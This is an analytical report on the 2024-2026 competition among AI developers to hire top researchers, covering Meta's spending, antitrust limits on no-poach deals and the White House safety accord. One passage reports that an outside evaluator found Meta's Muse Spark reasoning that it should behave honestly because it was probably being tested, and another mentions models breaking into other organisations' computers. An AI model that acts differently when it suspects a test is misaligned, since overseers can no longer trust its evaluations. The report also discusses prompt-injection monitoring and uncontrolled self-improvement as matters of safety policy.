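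According to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Spent $2.7 Billion to Rehire Character.AI Founder*, Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, asked whether Shazeer was "20 times as good as other people". Under the superstar argument, Shazeer did not need to be, because he would help direct one of the largest research budgets in the world.

Gemini 2.5 Pro topped Chatbot Arena about eight months after Shazeer's return. He co-led the Gemini work, but Google had also merged its two main AI laboratories in 2023 and designs its own chips, so his contribution is as hard to measure as that of Meta's recruits. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after returning. Five months later, Google still had one of the three strongest models on the Intelligence Index, though some of his work may have gone into it.

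Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) suggests that money from a company like Google may not hold such people because researchers also weigh compute, each lab's chance of leading and how its leaders would use their power. OpenAI and Anthropic could also offer shares that were not yet publicly traded and might rise much further. John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic two days after Shazeer's news, probably too soon for one departure to have caused the other.

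Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and sold OpenAI's models to its own customers, so its products were level with the leader's even though the models it built itself were well behind. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, co-founders of the chatbot company Inflection, and most of Inflection's 70 employees. Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $650 million, which Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) described as largely for a software licence.

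The Decoder divided Microsoft's payment into $620 million for the licence and $30 million for Inflection to waive its legal rights over the mass hiring. It considered the licence fee too high because Inflection's models could not compete with those of OpenAI and Google. Microsoft was evidently paying mainly for the staff, at about $9 million per person. Google paid nine times as much per person five months later, though it hired only the founders and some researchers in its deal, rather than nearly the whole company.

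Microsoft kept recruiting from DeepMind, which Suleyman had co-founded. A new contract with OpenAI that October allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own, and Suleyman announced a superintelligence team the following month. The strongest models of autumn 2026 nevertheless came from other companies. Microsoft could be patient because it still had access to OpenAI's models.

### xAI merges and spends

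Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build Grok, a family of language models. In February 2026 SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Soon afterwards Musk reorganised xAI into four groups and told its staff, "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

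*Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by mid-March, nine of xAI's 11 co-founders other than Musk had left, along with about a dozen senior engineers. By 28 March, The Next Web (2026) reported that the last two had also left. Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and had to be rebuilt from the foundations. He also apologised to talented people xAI had rejected over the years and went back through their applications.

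At a conference that month, Musk admitted that Grok trailed Google, Anthropic and OpenAI at writing code. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* says he aimed to catch up by mid-2026.

SpaceX's spending on AI was already rising steeply. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public share sale, reports capital spending on AI of $463 million in 2023, $5.6 billion in 2024 and $12.7 billion in 2025. Research spending in the AI business rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $5.1 billion in 2025. That business, which includes the social network X, made an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. SpaceX's satellite internet service made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, which was not enough to cover the loss, let alone the data centres. The share sale in June 2026 raised $75 billion.

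SpaceX used its new shares to buy staff and a product. In April 2026 it secured the right to buy Cursor, a popular coding assistant, for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to work with the company, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). It chose to buy, and the deal closed on 14 August at about double the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor in November 2025. xAI had already hired two of Cursor's senior people. The purchase brought more talent to the lab, which had lost dozens of engineers and data staff, and gave Cursor access to SpaceX's chips, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*.

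The $60 billion SpaceX paid in shares is about four times what Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI. But SpaceX also got a fast-growing business, so not all of the price was a cost of hiring.

For a while xAI seemed to be catching up. In August Musk shared a post showing Grok 4.6 tied with Claude Opus 5 at 59 points at the top of Artificial Analysis' index of agent tasks, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). In September he said Grok 4.7 was about level with Opus 5 but behind version 5.1, and that Grok 4.9 might match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话* (2026). Opus 5 had been out since at least late July, so his estimate put xAI roughly two months behind.

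On 10 November, Elon Musk said that the unreleased Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 and that Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 within months, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He has an interest in optimistic forecasts, so his admissions about current models are more credible than his predictions about later ones.

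The spending did bring in revenue. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled in one quarter, to $7.56 billion in the three months to September 2026. The AI business includes leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's contract alone is worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). If Anthropic paid that rate for the whole quarter, it supplied about half of the AI revenue.

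SpaceX therefore earns money by helping a competitor stay ahead of Grok. Like Meta, it can rent out its chips if its models disappoint, which may encourage companies that are behind to build more than they otherwise would. SpaceX spent another $16.4 billion on AI facilities and equipment in the same quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

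Musk expected to hold about 82 per cent of SpaceX's votes after the share sale, so few people could have stopped him. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the American securities regulator that SpaceX's filing left out the co-founders' departures, which investors needed to know about to value xAI. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reported the complaint four days after the shares began trading.

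### Apple licenses Google's technology

Apple made a profit of about $112 billion in its 2025 financial year, but it let Ruoming Pang and several of his colleagues go to Meta. In 2024 it had promised a much more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri. The next spring it postponed the new version, saying it needed more time to reach the quality it wanted.

In December 2025 Apple replaced its head of AI with Amar Subramanya, whom Microsoft had hired from Google months earlier. Apple was still hiring, though not on Meta's scale. *New report details Apple's AI shakeup* (Christoffel, 2026) describes upheaval inside the company as it changed course.

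On 8 June 2026 Apple presented new models that it had developed with Google, using the technology behind Gemini. Apple runs them on its own devices and servers (Charlton, 2026, *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*). This lets Apple keep control of its users' data, which simply renting Gemini might not. *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* (Christoffel, 2026) describes the new Siri as a big improvement that took longer than expected.

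If the estimate of about a billion dollars for Google's technology is right, Apple paid roughly what SpaceX spent on AI facilities and equipment every six days in the third quarter of 2026. But Apple depends on a rival that also makes phones and could raise its price. Bosworth gave that danger as a reason for Meta to have its own model. Apple could probably switch to another supplier, though, as long as several labs have models of similar quality.

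Apple may also have judged that it had less to lose. People reach ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse through phones, and Apple can sell them phones whichever assistant they use. That would change if a new kind of device replaced phones.

### Start-ups that stopped competing

The companies that sold their staff in 2024 had also fallen behind. Inflection had raised about $1.3 billion in 2023 to build a chatbot called Pi. The DeepLearning.AI article *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* reported that the company switched its focus from consumers to large companies after Microsoft hired its team. Late in 2024, Inflection's new chief executive, Sean White, said it had given up trying to build the next generation of models.

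Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* reported that Greylock, Dragoneer and some other investors would get back 1.5 times what they had put in. Microsoft's $650 million could pay that return on at most $433 million, a third of the money Inflection had raised, so it could not have given every investor the same return. An investor who doubts that a start-up can keep up has good reason to accept a modest profit.

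Adept, which was building AI agents and had raised more than $400 million, made a similar choice in June 2024. Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and most of its staff, and licensed its technology. Adept said that building both general models and a product would have required it to spend much of its attention on raising money for the models. In terms of the small contest described earlier, the prize for Adept was its whole business, but each unit of progress cost too much because Adept had to persuade investors to pay for it.

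After Shazeer left, Character.AI also stopped building its own models and decided to use open ones such as Meta's Llama. In June 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, whose leader, Ashish Vaswani, co-wrote the transformer paper with Shazeer. Axios called that deal part of an expected consolidation among start-ups.

These exits fit the discouragement effect better than anything the large companies did. But they did not reduce the total effort in the race by much, because the researchers mostly moved to richer companies that were still competing.

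### Slowing down for safety

A developer that fell behind and then delayed its models for safety would be the clearest counterexample to the idea that lagging developers escalate. Apple slowed down, and AFP's *Apple bets on AI again* (2026) called its approach more cautious than its rivals', but it delayed Siri for quality reasons. Inflection and Adept stopped because they lacked money.

Google was cautious when it was ahead. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google executives had told Shazeer and De Freitas that their chatbot did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Shazeer later called the company too timid about AI. After ChatGPT overtook Google, the company launched a chatbot within months. This is one case, but people worried about races would expect a developer to become less cautious after losing its lead.

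In July 2025, OpenAI was behind Meta and several Chinese companies in open-weight models, but it still postponed its own to run more safety tests. It released the model in early August. OpenAI was otherwise a leader and the delay lasted only weeks, so this is weak evidence of how a company would act if its whole position were at risk.

The companies compared here are known for bidding for talent, merging, licensing their technology or leaving the competition. A developer that fell behind and quietly spent longer on safety tests would attract much less attention, so these cases cannot show how rare that response is.

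### Which laggards bid

The table sorts the cases by three factors that might explain the developers' choices. Bidding here means paying heavily for a rival's or a start-up's people to keep building strong models.

| Company | Cash to bid with | AI threatens or is its main business | One person in control | Bid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Yes, it could change how people spend time online | Yes, Zuckerberg | Yes |
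| Google | Yes | Yes, chatbots answer questions people used to search for | No, two founders share most of the votes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes, AI can do much of what its software is for | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes, through SpaceX | Yes | Yes, Musk | Yes |
| Apple | Yes | Not yet | No | No |
| Inflection | No | Yes | Founders, with investors | No |
| Adept | No | Yes | Founders, with investors | No |
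| Character.AI | No | Yes | Founders, with investors | No |

Cash best predicts which companies bid, fitting seven of the eight cases and failing only for Apple. The threat to a company's main business explains Apple but fits only five cases, because it wrongly predicts that the start-ups would bid. Control by one person fits three to six cases, depending on whether founders who rely on investors count as in control.

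This fits the small contest, in which a company far behind may need both cheap money and a big prize to make staying in worthwhile. Control by one person seems to affect the size of the bet more than whether a company makes one. Google and Microsoft bid without a single controlling owner, but neither spent on one man's decision the way Zuckerberg and Musk did. If the person in control overestimates the prize, nobody else in the company can easily correct the mistake.

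Eight cases are too few to establish much of this. A factor that had nothing to do with bidding, and matched each case with even odds, would still match seven or more of the eight about 3.5 per cent of the time. With three such factors, there is a 10 per cent chance that at least one would do so. Changing a single judgement can also weaken the result. xAI depended on outside investors until the merger, and if that counts as lacking cash, the cash factor matches only six cases. There is a 37 per cent chance that at least one of three irrelevant factors would match six or more.

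The cases are also not independent, since Google's bid and Character.AI's exit are the same deal, as are Microsoft's bid and Inflection's exit. Amazon, which was also behind and paid for Adept's team, could reasonably have been in the table, as could the French developer Mistral. A better test would follow every developer that had a competitive model in early 2024, including those that changed little.

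## Effects on safety, and what could restrain the bidding

Bidding for researchers could make AI development more dangerous by adding another strong developer to the race, spreading powerful methods faster, leaving less time for testing, and pressuring managers to release something that justifies the cost. It could also make development safer, because recruits may bring safety practices with them, and researchers whom every lab wants can object to what their employer does with less risk to their careers.

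### Another contender, and methods that travel

The clearest effect of the spending is Meta's return to the top few developers. In Gan's model of the race, adding a fourth equal lab makes every lab go faster, but Meta was close to the leaders for only a few weeks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released stronger models after Muse Wonder, but they must have started work on them before it came out, so Meta's launch can't have prompted that work. It is harder to tell whether the leaders spent more over the previous year because they expected Meta to catch up.

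Researchers take methods with them when they change labs, so a dangerous technique that one lab handles carefully can reach a lab that doesn't. When Luke Metz joined Meta in August 2026, Fried called Metz the latest leading researcher to move between several rival labs.

But the faster spread of knowledge might also slow the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes a case in which every lab publishes its findings immediately. No lab can gain a lead by hurrying, so they all slow to the pace they would choose together. Job moves have a weaker effect because the knowledge arrives months late, goes only to the highest bidder and stays secret from everyone else. A lead is therefore worth a little less but still worth having. On balance, job moves could raise or lower the risk.

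### Time for testing

The best evidence that Meta did not cut testing short is Zuckerberg's written statement in September 2026 that the company had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He added, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would."

The agent does have protections that take time to build. In the September 2026 interview with Heath that Huxiu published in Chinese, Zuckerberg described separate monitoring agents that check what enters and leaves each user's virtual computer for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or email hijack the agent. They also ask the user to confirm risky steps. The agent itself needs permission to log in, pay or send sensitive information.

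But the product may also have been late because it didn't work well yet. In July Zuckerberg admitted that Meta's work on agents was not as far along as he had hoped. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the delay came from safety problems and how much from poor performance.

Zuckerberg told Heath that Meta releases a significant model update about once a month. When it announced Muse Spark in April 2026, Meta disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found the model more aware of being tested than any other Apollo had examined. The model often reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was probably in a test. This makes good test results less reassuring, since the model may act differently in ordinary use. Meta found early signs that the awareness changed the model's behaviour on a small subset of tests, but decided that this was no reason to hold the model back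 and released it. A developer with more time might have investigated first. However, Meta published the finding, which it could have kept quiet.

Developers in the lead also rush. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that leaders at OpenAI dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company some months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. OpenAI was not trying to recover from a failed model or justify a hiring spree, so competition alone can produce the same pressure to rush.

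According to Lichtenberg's *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026), Meta has raised the low end of its 2026 capital spending forecast at every quarterly report, from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October. In Witman's account, Susan Li warned Wang that the model had to work. That pressure gives a company good reason to test whether its model is useful, but much less reason to look for rare and dangerous behaviour.

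### Whether safety practice came with the recruits

In his June 2025 memo, Zuckerberg credited none of the 11 new researchers with work on safety. The Scale AI deal did bring in Summer Yue, who had led Scale's safety and evaluation lab and went on to work at MSL on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Zuckerberg also told Heath that Meta had brought in Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal, to design virtual machines whose contents even Meta can't read. Marlinspike had helped WhatsApp with encryption in 2014. This is the clearest case of a hire bringing protective methods to Meta, though they protect privacy and don't address the dangers of the model itself.

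Meta's published safety work improved after the hiring. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It committed Meta to stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe if Meta couldn't reduce the danger, and to withhold a model that would significantly help someone cause one. Two months later, the document accompanying Llama 4 described the tests for such risks in a few paragraphs and gave conclusions without detailed results. For Muse Spark, Meta used a revised framework that also covered loss of control, and it reported outside testing. Muse Spark's weights are private, so users cannot remove its safeguards as they can with an open-weight model.

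The recruits may have had little to do with this. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report on each new frontier model, so Meta would have had to do much of it anyway. In July 2025, at the height of the hiring, Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law it was meant to explain.

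The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has outside experts grade the main developers in its AI Safety Index. Meta got a D in both July and December 2025, scoring 1.06 and then 1.10 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Anthropic came top both times with a C+. The difference between Meta's two scores is too small to mean anything. Both editions came out before MSL had released a model, so they give a starting point for Meta but can't show whether the new lab did better.

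Meta did recruit safety specialists in June 2026, when it hired three founders of Virtue AI, a start-up that tests the security of AI systems, to stress-test its protocols (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI*). They were Bo Li, Sanmi Koyejo and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who co-directs a research centre on responsible AI (전, 2026, *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속*). Meta said at the time that reliable systems mattered because it served billions of people and was building more advanced agents.

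Their work with Meta ended a little over three months later. According to Gold's 2 October report, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (2026), Meta spokesman Andy Stone attributed the split to clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". He said MSL was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

A clash of styles is believable, since academics who ran their own company may not fit a lab that releases a model every month. But a company whose testers had been slowing it down would also give that explanation. Neither Meta nor the founders have given enough detail to tell which explanation is right. The timing is awkward for Meta either way, because three days earlier Zuckerberg had promised the White House a strong internal safety check, and ten days later Meta released its most capable model.

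Virtue AI had also worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards agency. If a lab hires the people behind a supplier that several labs use, the others may lose an outside tester, much as Scale's customers lost a neutral supplier of data. Labs can also share safety practices without hiring anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Meta belongs, has had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025, though *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that few details are public.

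### What sought-after staff can refuse

A researcher with offers from several labs can resign over safety and start work elsewhere the following month. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that its staff believed AI could kill everyone within a few years. ABC News credits such warnings with starting a debate among the industry's leaders about how to restrain the technology, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown the same month. Coxon's resignation evidently got a lot of attention, but how much it changed is less clear.

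The same pay can also keep people quiet. Someone with $24 million of shares vesting each year, like the Anthropic employee in the earlier example, would lose that amount for every year they spent objecting from outside the company.

Staff do not always use their power to push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs. The board gave way within days. Microsoft's offer made the threat credible, and staff used it to overrule the directors responsible for overseeing the company.

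### Why labs cannot agree to stop recruiting from each other

If each lab would be better off without the bidding war, an obvious solution is to agree not to recruit each other's staff. Some of the same companies have tried this before. In September 2010 the US Department of Justice accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing, mostly in pairs, not to cold-call one another's employees. The companies settled without paying a fine and promised to make no such agreements for five years. The department reached a similar settlement with the film company Lucasfilm that December.

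Employees then sued on behalf of about 64,000 people. Intuit, Pixar and Lucasfilm settled for $20 million. The other four companies offered $324.5 million, but Judge Lucy Koh rejected that as too low and approved $415 million in 2015. The combined $435 million came to about $6,800 a person before legal fees, and was less than the value of two of the $250 million packages that Meta reportedly offered individual researchers ten years later.

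Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer of Facebook (now Meta), told the court that in 2008 she refused Google's request to limit hiring of its staff. Facebook kept recruiting Google's engineers, which helped push Google to raise salaries across its whole workforce by at least 10 per cent in January 2011.

The agreements save employers money at the expense of staff. In the earlier auction, a researcher worth 200 to an employer received 150 because a rich newcomer would pay that much. If the two companies agreed not to compete and the next outsider would pay only 60, the researcher would receive 60 and the employer would keep the other 90.

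In 2016 the two American competition agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned that they would treat a plain no-poach agreement as a possible crime. They kept that position in new guidance in January 2025. Prosecutors have lost most of the criminal labour cases they took to trial, but companies still face civil suits like the one in California. In June 2025 the European Commission fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million over conduct that included a no-poach agreement. They made the agreement while Delivery Hero held only a minority stake in Glovo, so a stake like Meta's in Scale would not protect such an agreement.

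American law allows a limit on recruiting that is a necessary part of a genuine joint project, such as a promise not to hire away the partner's engineers while both work on it. The labs could not rely on this exception for a general truce. Arguing that bidding wars endanger the public would not help them either. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument from a society of engineers, which had claimed that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A lab may still decide on its own not to recruit from a rival or match its offers, as Anthropic did, as long as it reaches no understanding with anyone else.

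Fear of antitrust law also discourages agreements that might make AI safer. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) had already described the conflict between competition law and cooperation on AI before the present race. Felstead lists ways labs could cooperate, including joint testing, sharing accident reports and pausing when a model crosses a danger threshold. A pause looks like an agreement to restrict output, which competition law treats harshly. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case may deter labs even if they would win.

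In 2024 the US antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies with less official advice. One reason, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), was that the guidelines did not address new technologies such as AI. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only publicly released models, and an argument that antitrust concerns may have kept unreleased models out.

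A law could protect joint safety work without protecting a truce over staff. Testing a rival's model does nothing to lower anybody's pay.

### How regulators treat hiring by investment

Competition authorities have paid more attention to deals like Meta's with Scale. In July 2024 the American, British and European authorities issued a joint statement promising to scrutinise investments and partnerships between established companies and newcomers, as BTW Media reported. That September Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, combined with the licence, was a merger it could review. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter.

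The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger in substance. But the start-up was too small to meet the normal thresholds, and the Commission dropped the matter after a court ruling stopped national authorities from referring such cases to it. In the United States, the FTC inquired into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept, and both deals stood.

The British decision matters most for future deals because it means a company can't always escape review by hiring another company's staff instead of buying the company. A review could delay such a deal by months, and Meta structured its stake in Scale to avoid that.

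Merger control would do little about the rest of Meta's campaign. Making an offer to one OpenAI researcher doesn't involve buying a business, so regulators have no deal to review. They also judge deals by their effect on competition, and a lagging company that catches up by outbidding rivals for staff usually makes the market more competitive. That test doesn't address the worry that the labs are already racing too fast.

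### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Meta signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and poor alignment, have an internal team check that its controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent board committee oversight of the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

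Zuckerberg said at the White House that the companies needed to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start". Microsoft, which paid heavily for a start-up's staff in 2024, did not sign.

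The accord has no penalties and does not oblige the companies to publish audit results. It leaves open the possibility of writing the four layers into law later. It sets no limit on speed, and its promises concern safety controls, so each company can still recruit as it likes.

Gan uses the model to estimate what audits could achieve by making labs do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its compute spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. The drop is limited because labs would race harder once the danger was lower, putting the other 75 per cent of their compute into making models more capable and leaving none for customers. Adding a common limit on research would cut the chance to about 4 per cent. These figures depend on the scenario's assumptions, and the model does not represent the audits themselves, which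 might catch a dangerous AI model before release. But the comparison suggests that more safety work would reduce the risk much more if the race were also slowed.

### What Zuckerberg and Wang want

Zuckerberg has opposed a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's proposal quickly won support from Altman and Elon Musk, but on 15 September Zuckerberg wrote that each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at its own pace. CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) lists his reasons as competition and legal liability. Liability gives companies a real incentive to prevent ordinary harms such as a leaked password, but a much weaker one to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns.

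He also called it "quite dangerous" for labs to hold back their models, The Next Web reported that month. He told Heath that safety should come from a balance of power. His example was Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, which turned to open models for help after a break-in because it could not get access to some closed ones. He argued that many more institutions need such protection than the hundred or so best known. In July he had told the Financial Times that banning Chinese models was "not an effective solution", and had criticised rivals who wanted controls (Constantin, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models*).

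The argument works well for cybersecurity, where defenders with the same tools can find and fix holes first. It is weaker for biological weapons, because people can't be protected from a new pathogen as quickly as software can be fixed. Meta also limits how far it applies the argument. Zuckerberg told Heath that a company may keep some of its advanced technology private, and Meta has not released the weights of its strongest models.

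Wang sounded quite different in a post on 22 November. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software that checks proofs step by step, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Wang wrote that models would clearly become able to automate all AI research. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build their own successors, each better than the last. Kanchwala, in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, summarises one of his worries as research moving too fast for people to understand or monitor. Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Wang criticised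 colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and urged the industry to depart from its "default path".

Neither Wang nor Meta is known to support a ban on recursive self-improvement. Wang objected to self-improvement without constraints but did not propose a rule. When critics asked what he would do about it, he pointed to Meta's delay of Muse and to Zuckerberg's call for all labs, including Meta, to voluntarily commit most of their compute to serving people. Some members of Congress want to go much further and ban superintelligence itself.

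Gan's model gives a rough idea of what Zuckerberg's proposal could achieve. If every lab cut the share of its compute spent on research into more capable models from 50 to 25 per cent, and gave 70 per cent to customers and 5 per cent to safety, the dangerous period would lengthen from 18 months to about 22 and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 66 per cent. This would help far less than the stricter common rule, and only if every lab kept its promise.

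### Sincere alarm or a challenger's interest

One reason to think Wang was sincere is the timing. He had just watched a rival's AI help solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which would make many people revise their expectations. The warning was also bad publicity for his employer. In August Zuckerberg had complained in an essay that AI developers' talk was "filled with doom", and now his chief AI officer was adding to it. Lichtenberg reports that the post had more than 8 million views within half a day. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, responded by demanding a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, which would stop Wang's lab. Someone looking for a commercial advantage would probably have asked for something narrower.

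The case for self-interest rests more on Meta's position than on Wang's motives. By the time he wrote, Meta had again fallen well behind the leaders. The labs with the best models have the most to gain from using them for research, so a limit on self-improvement would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than Meta. Meta would also lose less than they would by promising most of its compute to users, because it has 3.6 billion of them and needs them to adopt its agent. A slowdown for everyone would have kept Meta behind, and Zuckerberg opposed it. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, interpreted his opposition as an attempt to prevent anything from hindering Meta's effort to catch up.

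Meta's enthusiasm for self-improvement has also changed. In a public letter of July 2025, during the hiring spree, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, and presented this as progress towards superintelligence. He may have changed his mind as the danger became clearer, or he may have noticed that other labs were going to get there first.

Meta has not asked for a law with inspections, which counts against the cynical reading. A company that wanted to restrain its rivals would ask for one, since a leading lab can ignore a voluntary promise. Meta could still gain a little from the promise by making its rivals' research look irresponsible.

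Wang's alarm is probably real, while Meta's official position fits its commercial interest more closely. A person can sincerely fear something that would also hurt their company. Meta could make its position more credible by supporting a verified limit that also applied to Meta, or simply by publishing how it divides its compute between customers and research.
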